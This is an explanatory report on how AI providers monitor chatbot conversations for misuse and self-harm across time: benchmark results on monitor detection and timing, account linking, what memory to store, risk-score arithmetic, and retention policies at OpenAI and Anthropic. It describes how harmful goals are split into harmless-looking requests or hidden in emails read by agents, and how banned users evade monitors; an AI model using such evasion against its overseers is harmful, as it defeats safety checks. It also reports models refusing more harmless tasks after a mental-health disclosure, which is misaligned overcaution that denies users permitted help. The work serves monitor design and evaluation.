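A monitor can also identify the right cases but flag them at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email) and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In others, the agent reads a harmful instruction in something like an email.

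The researchers gave each harmful transcript a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be far too early, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent anything.

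On the split-up requests, with flags on at most 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged its overall intent caught 96%. But the whole-conversation monitor could place its first flag inside the harm window in only 17% of harmful transcripts, compared with 33% for the single-message monitor. The best set-up, which pulled out relevant quotations and then scored them, reached 50%.

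The two monitors differed in what they judged as well as in what they read, so these results don't mean that history makes timing worse. Pramod and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the whole conversation but, like the single-message monitor, judged only the agent's latest action. It caught 94% and got the timing right in 43%, so history improved both detection and timing when the task stayed the same. What a monitor judges can matter more than how much it reads. When harmful instructions were hidden in an email or other tool result, the monitor that judged overall intent did little better than chance, even though it read the full conversation.

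Most of the badly timed flags came too early, which matters for privacy because an early flag can expose someone to review before anything harmful has happened. Pramod and colleagues looked at 21 of these flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps. In one case, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful. Some of the apparent failure comes from strict scoring, since the whole-conversation monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. Allowing a four-message tolerance raised the timing scores of five set-ups by 14 to 27 percentage points.

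On most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The researchers count these as false positives because no harm followed. A company that wants to find dangerous users might disagree, since a refused request can still reveal what someone intends.

One model wrote all the agents' replies, and AI raters marked where the windows opened. When two different models rated 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message for 67.5% of them. A false positive rate of 10% would also be unusable on a large consumer service. In the example service, it would flag about 100,000 harmless people a week. Because every transcript is a single conversation, the benchmark supports reading whole conversations but doesn't show whether to keep anything afterwards.

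Human experts also disagree about when a conversation becomes unsafe. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor from the company Sword Health on 400 simulated chats about self-harm and violence, using labels from a panel of five psychologists. The monitor caught 92% of the unsafe conversations but only 57% of the unsafe turns, and in 21% of unsafe conversations its first flag came at least two turns late. When several psychologists judged the same conversation unsafe, they disagreed by more than one turn about where the danger began in 25% of cases. A company that tests a monitor's timing should probably accept a first flag anywhere within a range of messages as correct.

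The error rate also depends on how conversations are labeled. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority instead, the same monitor's precision on harm to others (the share of its flags that were correct) fell from 84% to 55%.

### How much history self-harm detection needs

Most research on longer histories uses public posts, because researchers can rarely get years of private chats. It has produced useful measures of how long systems take to flag someone. In the 2025 eRisk contest, systems received each user's discussion threads one at a time and could raise an alert at any point, but could not withdraw it. The simplest measure of delay is the median number of posts a system reads before it correctly flags someone. Another measure, ERDE, is an error score that penalizes correct alerts more the later they come.

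The organizers also combine accuracy and delay in one number. They first calculate a penalty for a correct alert after *k* posts:

penalty(*k*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078(*k* − 1)))

The penalty is 0 after the first post and rises towards 1. Speed is one minus the median penalty, and the final score is F1 multiplied by speed. The most accurate system in 2025 had an F1 of 0.85 and flagged depressed users after a median of eight posts, for a penalty of about 0.03, a speed of 0.97 and a final score of 0.82. A slower system, which needed 69 posts, had a speed of 0.74. These measures count only posts, and eight posts might take an afternoon or half a year, so a company can't derive a retention period from them.

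Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Signs*, tried to predict which teenagers on a Dutch help forum would later write about suicidal thoughts or behaviour, using only their earlier activity. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of at-risk users caught and the share of other users correctly not flagged. The model was given at most 30 interactions per user, which covered the whole earlier history of more than 90% of users. It relied on a combination of posts instead of a few revealing ones, so a monitor that kept only the most alarming message might lose much of the signal.

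Their model caught 71% of the at-risk teenagers, but nine in ten of its flags were wrong. The figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the users who never went on to write such a post. Blum and colleagues accept the false flags because they think missing someone at risk is much worse than checking on someone who isn't. That is reasonable if a flag leads to an offer of help, but less so if it leads to a call to the teenager's parents.

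Other studies differ on how much a long history helps. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.884 from three posts and 0.893 from a full history, a difference of 24 correct classifications among 6,088 users. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) found a steadier gain. Its C-index, roughly how often a model correctly predicts which of two users will seek help sooner, rose from 0.677 with the ten latest posts to 0.763 with the full history. The paper recommends using the full history whenever it is available.

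That recommendation makes sense if accuracy is the only aim. Under the minimum necessary rule, the company would have to look for a smaller record that serves the same purpose. The number of posts was itself a strong predictor in the Reddit study, so storing a count without any text might provide part of the gain.

More data can make predictions worse. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 Reddit users who later posted in a suicide forum with 500 who never took part in mental health forums. A model given users' own posts had an F1 of 0.84. Adding their comments lowered it to 0.78, and pooling those with replies and other people's posts lowered it to 0.64. The researchers attribute the declines to noise. Their model could also read only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at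 a time, so the extra text may have displaced the useful posts.

The best version, with an F1 of 0.90, combined users' own posts with posts by the people closest to them in the online network. The equivalent for a chatbot company would be reading the chats of a user's friends to assess the user. That would be very hard to defend, because the friends confided in the chatbot for their own reasons and the company would be using their chats as evidence about someone else.

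None of these studies used conversations with chatbots, and none compared short and long histories at the low false positive rates that a large service would need. A company could reasonably start with a few recent items and justify each extension. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a product that uses far less history. After a confirmed suicide flag, Ash, a mental health chatbot, monitors its own replies more closely for at most five turns or until the session ends. That may be enough for escalation within a chat, but the extra monitoring does not carry over when someone comes back the next day.

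### Splitting and merging

Memory helps only if the provider attaches it to the right person. Of the two linking errors described earlier, splitting one person's history lowers the risk score, while merging several people's histories raises it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Monday's complaint adds 3 points to a risk score, Thursday's question adds 4, and the threshold is 6. If both messages come from one account, the score reaches 7 and the monitor raises a flag. If the user writes from a work account on Monday and a personal one on Thursday, the two accounts score 3 and 4, and the monitor flags neither.

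Merging two people's activity can raise a flag that neither would have raised alone. A father uses the family tablet to complain about a colleague. His daughter uses the same account to ask how to find out where her teacher parks, because the class wants to decorate the car. The account scores 7, although the father alone would have scored 3 and the daughter 4. Couples commonly share subscriptions, siblings share devices, and a library or homeless shelter may have one computer for everyone. Merging errors therefore probably fall more heavily on people who can't afford their own device or subscription.

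A merged record can also expose one member of a household to another. If the provider emails the account holder about signs of self-harm, a parent may learn what a teenager said in confidence. A warning prompted by a woman's questions about violence at home could reach the partner she is afraid of.

A stricter linking rule, such as requiring the same login, usually merges fewer people into one record but splits more people across several. A looser rule that also counts a shared device or network address does the reverse, and in a student residence it could merge hundreds of people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stateful monitor's usefulness depends on how reliably the provider can link requests.

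A provider can limit the damage by matching the consequence to the strength of the link. A shared network address might justify a more careful answer but should never be enough for a ban. Separate profiles on a family account would prevent some merging if people use them. The provider can also wait to link accounts until reviewers have confirmed that one of them broke the rules. It would still need to keep login records for a time, but it would not have to map connections among people nobody suspects. However, it would miss a campaign in which each account looks innocent.

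### Why wider linking leads to identity checks

As long as accounts are free and easy to open, someone who loses one can open another. A provider that wants to link a person's accounts more reliably will look for an identifier that is harder to replace, such as a phone number, a payment card or a government document. Each of these requires the provider to collect more personal data.

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that banned users can move to another company's model or use several at once to avoid detection. It suggests central reporting so that developers can warn one another. To act on a warning about a person, a second company would need a way to recognize that person among its own users.

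De Mello Barreto's precedent for record-keeping is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made US banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction. De Mello Barreto would focus any similar AI rule on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons, and warns that AI conversations can expose intimate thoughts in a way that bank records don't.

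Identity checks harm anonymous users the most. Areias and colleagues note that fears about anonymity and stigma can keep people from seeking help, and Blum and colleagues cite research showing that over two-thirds of people who die by suicide had no contact with professional mental health care in the preceding year. Some of them may talk about suicide only in an anonymous chat. A service that required a passport before they could chat could deter the people its suicide monitor is supposed to help. It could also deter an employee who wants to ask how to report fraud, or a gay teenager in a hostile home.

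Some people have no identity documents. They include migrants without papers, homeless people who have lost theirs, teenagers who never had any, and people who left their passport behind when they fled a violent partner. People who do have documents face a different risk. An identity check can tie their legal name to a file of their most alarming remarks, which makes the file more dangerous if it leaks and easier for police to use.

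Identity checks help mainly against banned users who return and campaigns that need many accounts. A check shows who opened an account but not who is typing. The father and daughter on the family tablet would still share one risk score, and a thief with a stolen login would inherit the owner's verified status. A provider could require checks only for its most dangerous capabilities, much as OpenAI reviews applicants to its separate programme for security researchers, and let people use ordinary chat without giving a name.

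In the invented figures above, linking accounts raised the number of cases caught each week from 70 to 75. Suppose linking required identity checks for all one million users, and one in 100 could not or would not show a document. Then 10,000 people would lose the service so that the monitor could catch five more cases a week. To justify this, the company would have to show that those five cases were very grave and that few of the 10,000 were in danger themselves.

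## What to store: transcripts, excerpts, summaries or scores

A company that links each account's conversations over a week must decide what to store about them, from full transcripts to a single score. This choice determines what the monitor can detect later, how much a thief would learn from the record, and whether anyone can check the monitor's results.

### Five forms of memory

The table uses the earlier example of the angry user, who complained about a colleague on Monday and asked on Thursday how to find out where someone parks, and whose third chat contained a draft chapter about a stalker. Rescoring means recalculating the risk after the company improves a classifier or finds a mistake.

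| Form | What the monitor keeps | What it detects | What it reveals if read or stolen | Review, appeal and rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message and reply | Anything the text shows, including warning signs that nobody knew about at the time | Everything, including tax questions and an unpublished novel | Allows all three |
| Rolling window | The latest messages, such as the last 50 | Harm that builds up quickly | Recent chats in full | Allows all three, for messages still in the window |
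| Selected excerpts | The most suspicious messages | Harm that builds up slowly, if each step looks somewhat suspicious | The user's most alarming lines, out of context | Allows some of each, but the draft chapter may be missing |
| Written summary | "Angry with a former colleague; later asked where someone parks" | Connections that the summarizer noticed | A suspicion in plain language | Weak, unless it points back to the chats |
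| Risk score | 5.5 | Repeated signals of kinds chosen in advance | That the monitor suspects the user, and how strongly | Allows none on its own |

Storing full transcripts allows the most accurate monitoring but protects privacy the least. Companies that keep them are also tempted to use them for other purposes. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, describes reports that OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT logs, some of which contained personal information. The aim was to improve answers, which has little to do with catching dangerous users.

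A rolling window limits the harm to privacy by automatically dropping old messages, but harmless messages push out suspicious ones. If the angry user spends Tuesday and Wednesday on a tax return, a window of 50 messages may no longer contain Monday's complaint when the question about parking arrives. A window measured in days avoids this, but it stores far more about heavy users than about light ones.

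Stored excerpts stay in memory no matter how much the user writes afterwards. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that keeping a small store of each user's most suspicious requests detected misuse better than judging each request on its own. The drawback is that the monitor keeps what looks suspicious and drops the context that might explain it. For example, it may keep a paragraph in which a man waits beside a car but drop the chapter heading that shows it is fiction. A company can reduce this bias by also storing the messages before and after each excerpt and a count of all the user's conversations, since three suspicious conversations out of ten are much stronger evidence of misuse than three out of a thousand.

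A written summary can record how details relate, for instance that the person whose car the user asked about may be the colleague mentioned on Monday. But the summary is an interpretation, usually by a language model, and whoever reads it later may mistake it for fact.

### What a few sentences can reveal

A summary takes up much less space than a transcript, but it can be just as intimate. The notes ChatGPT keeps for personalization are the closest public equivalent to a monitor's notes. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of them from chat histories that users had donated. They found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of the notes, and psychological information in 52%, mostly about what the person wanted or planned. One note recorded a named user's fear of failure in major career decisions. The 28% is a rough figure because GPT-4o labeled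 the notes, and it agreed with human labels on personal data only 74% of the time.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, had a language model rate the privacy risk of the health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and 7,051 memory notes from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 3.6% of each fell into the two highest risk classes, so the average note was no safer than the average conversation. But there were only 256 high-risk notes, compared with about 6,500 high-risk conversations, so a thief who stole only the notes would get much less high-risk information.

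Summarizing also changed what the information meant. Users asked about passing symptoms, and ChatGPT stored them as lasting conditions, such as "a persistent dry cough". Some notes combined identifying details, such as a farmer's work, age and attendance at a local programme for severe depression. The researchers altered the details of this example to protect the user.

Zaman and Hoque argue that this violates contextual integrity, because people describe a symptom expecting it to stay in that chat. They did not ask the users what they expected, so the argument relies on earlier research about how people think chatbots work. Whatever users expect, the change of tense is a problem for a safety monitor because it can turn "was angry with a former colleague on Monday" into "holds a grievance against a former colleague", which makes one bad day look like a lasting trait. Dating every sentence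 and keeping it in the past tense would cost the company almost nothing.

### Why one number can be enough

A score avoids these disclosures because it contains no text. Under one condition, it still keeps all the evidence in the monitor's signals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier looks for one signal, such as a wish to hurt a particular person, which appears in 20% of dangerous users' conversations and 2% of harmless users' conversations. A conversation with the signal multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous by 20/2, or 10. A conversation without it multiplies them by 80/98, or about 0.82. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the user is dangerous divided by its probability if the user is harmless.

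The condition is that signals are independent given the user's true state. In other words, among dangerous users, a signal in one conversation makes a signal in the next neither more nor less likely, and the same is true among harmless users. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio *n*

In the example service, 100 of the million users are dangerous, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999. If a user shows the signal in three of ten conversations, the multipliers come to 10³ × 0.816⁷, or about 242. This raises the odds to about 0.024, a probability of about 2.4%. Counting people gives the same answer. On average, 20.1 of the 100 dangerous users and 833 of the 999,900 others would show exactly three signals in ten conversations. A user with this record is more than 200 times as likely to be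 dangerous as the average user, but over 97% of users with this record are harmless.

Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying ratios, because sums are easier to handle. The score starts at zero and changes after each conversation:

new score = old score + ln(likelihood ratio)

Each conversation with the signal adds 2.30 to the score, and each one without it subtracts 0.20, so three signals in ten conversations give a score of 5.49. The starting odds are −9.21 on the same scale, so the total is −3.72, which converts to a probability of 2.4%.

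The calculation uses only the sum of the logarithms, so two users with the same starting odds and the same score have the same probability of being dangerous, whatever order their signals came in. The next conversation will change both probabilities by the same rule. A score with this property is called a sufficient statistic. The monitor can delete its record of the ten earlier results and keep updating the score just as accurately.

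This result applies to the signals, not the text they came from. If the classifier did not check for questions about parked cars, the score contains nothing about them, and no later calculation can recover that information. The sum's accuracy also depends on the two percentages, which a company would have to estimate from a few confirmed cases.

### Users who change

The plain sum assumes that a user is either dangerous throughout or harmless throughout. Someone who has used a chatbot peacefully for years may start planning an attack after losing a job. After 200 conversations without the signal, that user's score would be about −40.6, and it would take 18 conversations with the signal to bring it back to zero. In the audit by Zaman and Hoque, a quarter of users had roughly 200 conversations or more.

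One solution comes from factory quality control, where engineers need to notice when a machine that worked well starts to go wrong. The method is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln(likelihood ratio))

The score equals the strongest evidence of danger from any unbroken run of conversations ending with the latest one, so earlier harmless conversations do not offset later warning signs.

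Another solution is to let old evidence fade. The monitor multiplies the old score by a number *d* between 0 and 1 before it adds the new evidence:

new score = *d* × old score + ln(likelihood ratio)

If *d* is 0.9, a signal loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each new conversation. Quiet conversations lose weight in the same way, so no number of them can push the score below about −2. A company could also make the score fade with time, so that a user who stops chatting doesn't keep a high score indefinitely.

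The following scores all come from three signals in ten conversations.

| When the signals appeared | Plain sum | Reset at zero | Fading, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three conversations, then seven quiet ones | 5.49 | 5.49 | 1.93 |
| Seven quiet conversations, then three signals | 5.49 | 6.91 | 5.47 |

Fading suits harms in which a recent remark matters much more than an old one, as it often does with suicidal thoughts. It works badly against a patient attacker, whose early steps may have faded by the time the later ones arrive. Resetting at zero finds sudden changes, but it is more likely to flag harmless people the more they chat. They have more opportunities to produce a run of signals by chance, and their long quiet stretches don't count in their favour. Neither score converts directly into a probability, so the company has to choose a threshold by testing it and weighing the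 harm from false alarms against the harm from missed threats.

### When signals depend on each other

Real conversations are not independent, and assuming that they are can cause very large errors. A novelist who writes about a stalker on Monday will probably continue the chapter on Tuesday. Suppose that any user, dangerous or harmless, whose last conversation contained the signal has a 50% chance of repeating it in the next. The first signal still multiplies the odds by 10, but the second and third don't change them, because they are equally likely from both kinds of user.

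A monitor that assumes the signals are independent would multiply the odds of danger by 10 for each of three signals in a row and reach a probability of 9.1%, when the correct figure is 0.1%. The people most exposed to this error are those with a lasting, innocent reason to discuss violence, such as crime writers, criminal lawyers and assault survivors.

The monitor can correct for simple repetition by storing a second number that records whether the last conversation contained the signal, and using different ratios when it did. If the dependence comes from the subject of the conversations, the monitor must also store some record of the subject, which is closer to storing a summary.

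Dependence between signals can also make the score too low. Suppose that in a given week 20% of dangerous users complain about a colleague and 4% ask how to find someone's car, compared with 10% and 2% of harmless users. Each signal doubles the odds, so a score that adds them multiplies the odds by 4. Suppose also that every dangerous user who asks about a car has complained, while harmless users do the two things independently. Then 4% of dangerous users do both, compared with 0.2% of harmless ones, and the pair should multiply the odds by 20. The sum misses most of the evidence in the combination, and the system was given a memory to detect such combinations.

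### Why nobody can contest a bare score

Suppose the novelist learns that ChatGPT has become more cautious because of a score of 5.49, and appeals. The reviewer can't tell from the score which conversations raised it or what they were about. The novelist doesn't know which conversations to explain as fiction. If the score came from a shared tablet, nobody can separate the daughter's points from the father's.

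A company that stores only the total can't correct its own mistakes either. Suppose it discovers that the signal appears in 5% of harmless conversations instead of 2%. The signal should then have multiplied the odds by 4, and the user with three signals in ten conversations should have a probability of about 0.2% instead of 2.4%. The company can't recalculate the total exactly because it doesn't know how many signals went into it.

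Storing a ledger with each signal's date, type, points added to the score and classifier version would solve some of these problems. The company could then correct the weights, remove signals from a period when someone else was using the account, and tell the novelist which days to explain. But the ledger reveals more than the score does, and an entry like "violence, 3 March" beside a name is damaging if it leaks. The company also still couldn't run a better classifier on the conversation, because the ledger doesn't include the text.

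A score alone can be enough for a mild, reversible step, such as a more careful answer, but not for a ban or a report to the police, because a reviewer would have no text to read.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI carries safety information between chats as written notes called safety summaries, which it announced on May 14, 2026. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier conversations that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The company keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

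Mental health experts, including specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention, advised OpenAI on how much earlier context to use, when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. At launch, the work covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said it might later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that it had designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

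| Type of case | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The results across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Only these results bear on stored memory, since ChatGPT can already read the earlier part of its current conversation. For harm to others, the gain was much larger across conversations than within one. This may be because people who plan violence tend to spread the signs over several chats, but the test cases differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

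OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave most dangerous cases without a safe response. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries.

The company checked the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, so they were almost always about the right subject but less reliable about the facts. The factuality average doesn't show how serious the errors were. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a small flaw, or that about one in six was completely wrong and the rest were perfect.

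The study by Dash and colleagues helps interpret the number because it gives the full distribution of ratings for ChatGPT's personalization notes. The notes averaged 4.25 on a similar scale. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as directly stated by the user or a fair paraphrase, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o could not see a file the user had uploaded. If safety summaries had a similar pattern, nearly one in ten would contain a claim with little or no basis. The rate may be higher or lower, since OpenAI writes the summaries with a different model for a different purpose.

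OpenAI also tested ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. We can infer little from this about the novelist, whose conversations are harmless but not ordinary. In its announcement, OpenAI did not give a false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless users for whom ChatGPT stores a worrying summary or shows unnecessary caution. It also did not say how long it keeps the summaries or whether users can see what they contain.

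Users have much more control over the personalization notes than over the safety summaries. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to view, correct and delete the notes but describes no such controls for the summaries. Switching personalization off does not stop ChatGPT from using safety context in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Even a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history, can draw on safety information from earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The risk that dangerous users would evade the monitor is a good reason to keep the safety feature on, but a weaker reason to stop people from reading their summaries, or at least disputing them.

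### What a wrong sentence does later

*HaluMem* (2025), a set of tests for AI memory systems, distinguishes fabricated, erroneous, conflicting and missing information. These errors can occur when a system extracts a memory or updates one. All four could occur in summaries about the angry user. A summary could include a threat the user never made, or name a current colleague instead of a former one. Two summaries could conflict on whether the stalker is a character. A summary could also be accurate but omit that the user was writing a novel.

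Stored notes can confuse fiction with fact. Dash and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, apparently for a piece of writing. ChatGPT stored a note that the person's occupation had changed to creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. That error is harmless, but a similar one involving a draft chapter about a stalker could attribute a character's plans to the user.

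Once a false statement is in memory, it tends to stay there, and the system tends to cite it as evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put errors into an AI system's memory and tracked how they affected its answers. Distorted records raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. In a small test of 11 cases where the memory missed an update, the system answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with never in the control. For the angry user, the missed update might be a message on Wednesday saying the colleague had apologized.

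The damage depended on whether the system had other evidence. A full transcript would often provide it, but if a summary has replaced the transcript, the system has nothing to check the error against.

An error stored in a system's memory may persist after the conversation has been corrected. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 dialogues and gave the system either a correct answer or an almost identical one with a single false claim. They let the false claim enter the system's memory, the user's next question, both or neither. The error generally faded over the dialogue, but it lasted longer when it had entered through memory. In some cases it disappeared from ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about it directly.

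Xiao and colleagues then tested repairs. Correcting the questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. The main experiments used two small models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ChatGPT. Still, correcting the memory helped more than correcting the questions, which is a problem when users can't see the stored summaries. A novelist who gets a strange refusal can explain in the chat that the stalker is fictional, but that may leave the stored sentence unchanged.

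Accurate information about a user can also have unwanted effects. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks with three different introductions: no biography, a short biography about an office job and hobbies, or the same biography with the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On harmless tasks, the average score of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 59.5% without a biography, 50.7% with it and 44.6% with the added sentence. Several other models also refused more harmless requests after the disclosure, while GPT-5 mini hardly changed.

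The effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the drop came from the ordinary biography, so some models may have worked less well with any extra text about the user. But the sentence named no diagnosis and was unrelated to the tasks. A summary that mentions a suicidal crisis could have a stronger effect on months of later requests, including ones about cooking or job applications, unless the system hides it from the model during unrelated requests. OpenAI tries to prevent this with a rule that ChatGPT uses summaries only for serious safety concerns.

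An error in a summary can also be counted several times in a risk score. Suppose a summary wrongly says that a user "threatened a colleague", and a classifier processes it before classifying each new conversation. The error makes the next three conversations look suspicious, so the monitor counts three signals and multiplies the odds by 1,000, even though all three depend on the same mistake. To avoid this, the classifier that adds points to the score should process the new conversation without the summary, or the monitor should count the summary only once.

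### Combining the forms

A company can store different forms of memory for different users. In the example service, the monitor could keep a score and a ledger for all million users and store readable text only about those who have shown a signal. Suppose that everyone has ten conversations and that the signals are independent. If the monitor starts storing excerpts at the first signal, it will hold readable records on about 183,000 people, including 89 of the 100 dangerous ones. If it waits for a second signal, it will hold readable records on about 16,200 people, including 62 of the dangerous ones.

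Waiting for the second signal misses the 27 users, and it also means the first suspicious message is gone by then, unless the company has kept the chat for another reason. Most consumer services have, so their monitors can store a pointer to the original message instead of a copy. After a flag, a reviewer can follow the pointer and read the surrounding conversation. This avoids creating a separate file of alarming remarks and lets the reviewer check a summary against what the user wrote. It doesn't work for organisations with zero data retention, because the original message no longer exists.

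Pointers also make the outcome depend on what the user has deleted. If a novelist deletes a draft chapter for privacy, the points it added stay in the score, but the best evidence of the novelist's innocence is gone. Removing the points along with the chat would be fairer to the novelist, but it would also let a dangerous user erase their score by deleting their chats.

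## How long to keep the records

A pointer to a chat helps a reviewer only while the chat still exists, and a note about a user's anger on Monday is useful on Thursday only if the company still has it. Every stored record therefore needs a retention period, the time the company keeps it before deleting it. Many companies use round numbers such as 30 or 90 days. A company can choose a better period by measuring how much time passes between warning signs in real cases.

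### Finding the point where more days add little

The company starts with confirmed cases of harm that no single conversation would have revealed. For each case, it measures the time between the earliest conversation a reviewer needed to see and the one that finally made the harm clear. For the angry user, that gap is three days. If several combinations of messages would have been enough, the company uses the one with the shortest gap.

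The company then plots the share of cases that each possible period would cover. In an invented example, it could link the signs in 60% of cases within 7 days, 80% within 30 days and 85% within 90 days. Each extra day adds about 0.87 percentage points (20/23) between day 7 and day 30, but only about 0.08 points (5/60) between day 30 and day 90. Unless it has a special reason to keep the records longer, the company should keep them for about 30 days.

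The number of messages at risk keeps growing at the same rate. The table assumes that users send 10 million messages a day.

| Retention period | Cases the company can link | Gain per extra day since the previous row | Messages held at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 60% | – | 70 million |
| 30 days | 80% | 0.87 points | 300 million |
| 90 days | 85% | 0.08 points | 900 million |

Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 means holding another 600 million messages to link five more cases in every hundred. A shorter period reduces how much a thief can take by copying the database once, but it does less against a thief who stays in the system for months and reads new messages as they arrive.

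Keeping records longer also produces more coincidental matches. Suppose that a million harmless users each complain about a colleague once a year on average, and ask how to find someone's car once every ten years, at random and unrelated times. Of the roughly 100,000 car questions they would ask each year, about 1,900 would follow a complaint within 7 days, 7,900 within 30 days and 21,900 within 90 days. The company would link more of the real cases, but false matches would grow much faster.

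How long to keep records also depends on how much a case is worth, which the curve doesn't show. A company might keep records for 7 days to catch spam and 90 days to catch planned biological attacks, provided it keeps only the records relevant to such attacks for the full 90 days. It should also test periods between the ones in the table, because most of the gain after day 30 might come by day 40.

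With this method, a company that has always deleted records after 30 days will find no cases with a 60-day gap, because the first message was deleted before the second arrived. Its curve will flatten at 30 days even if many real cases take longer. To find longer gaps, it could study confirmed offenders who had left years of chats in their accounts, though people who never delete their chats may not be typical.

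If the retention period is published, attackers may also wait for it to end, for example until day 31 when records are kept for 30 days. Waiting at least slows them down, and a risk score that fades over time can preserve some of the earlier evidence after the text is deleted.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic imposed a retention period for safety monitoring in 2026, and many of its business customers objected. The rule took effect on June 9 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies to models whose capabilities create elevated risk if misused.

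The rule affected only organizations with zero data retention, whether they used Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To use the new models, they had to turn storage on, in some cases by creating a separate workspace or subscription. They could keep using older models under their existing terms.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule included state-sponsored espionage, data extortion, and attackers who keep rewording a forbidden request. It later added that it had not introduced the rule to train on business data.

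The wording left some doubt about when the data would be deleted. One help page says it will be deleted automatically after 30 days, while *Covered Models* says it will be kept for "at least 30 days" and then deleted. Anthropic had used the phrase "at least 30 days" since June. That wording assures the safety team that the records will be available for 30 days, but it doesn't set the maximum that a customer worried about privacy needs.

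Both pages also make exceptions for legal duties and for safety, with one page exempting flagged data and the other exempting data under a safety investigation. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and that month it previewed a system that would look for patterns over time and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or answers.

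Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, also declined because it would have had to expose its private test questions. A bank or law firm that lets a new company store its data may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. Some also hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents.

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records in cloud storage they control. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. By November, Anthropic had extended the offer to Fable 5.2 and still said the system would arrive in phases.

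The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. The 30-day minimum is still the default. A temporary exemption covers Fable models that eligible organizations use for their own internal applications, and some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

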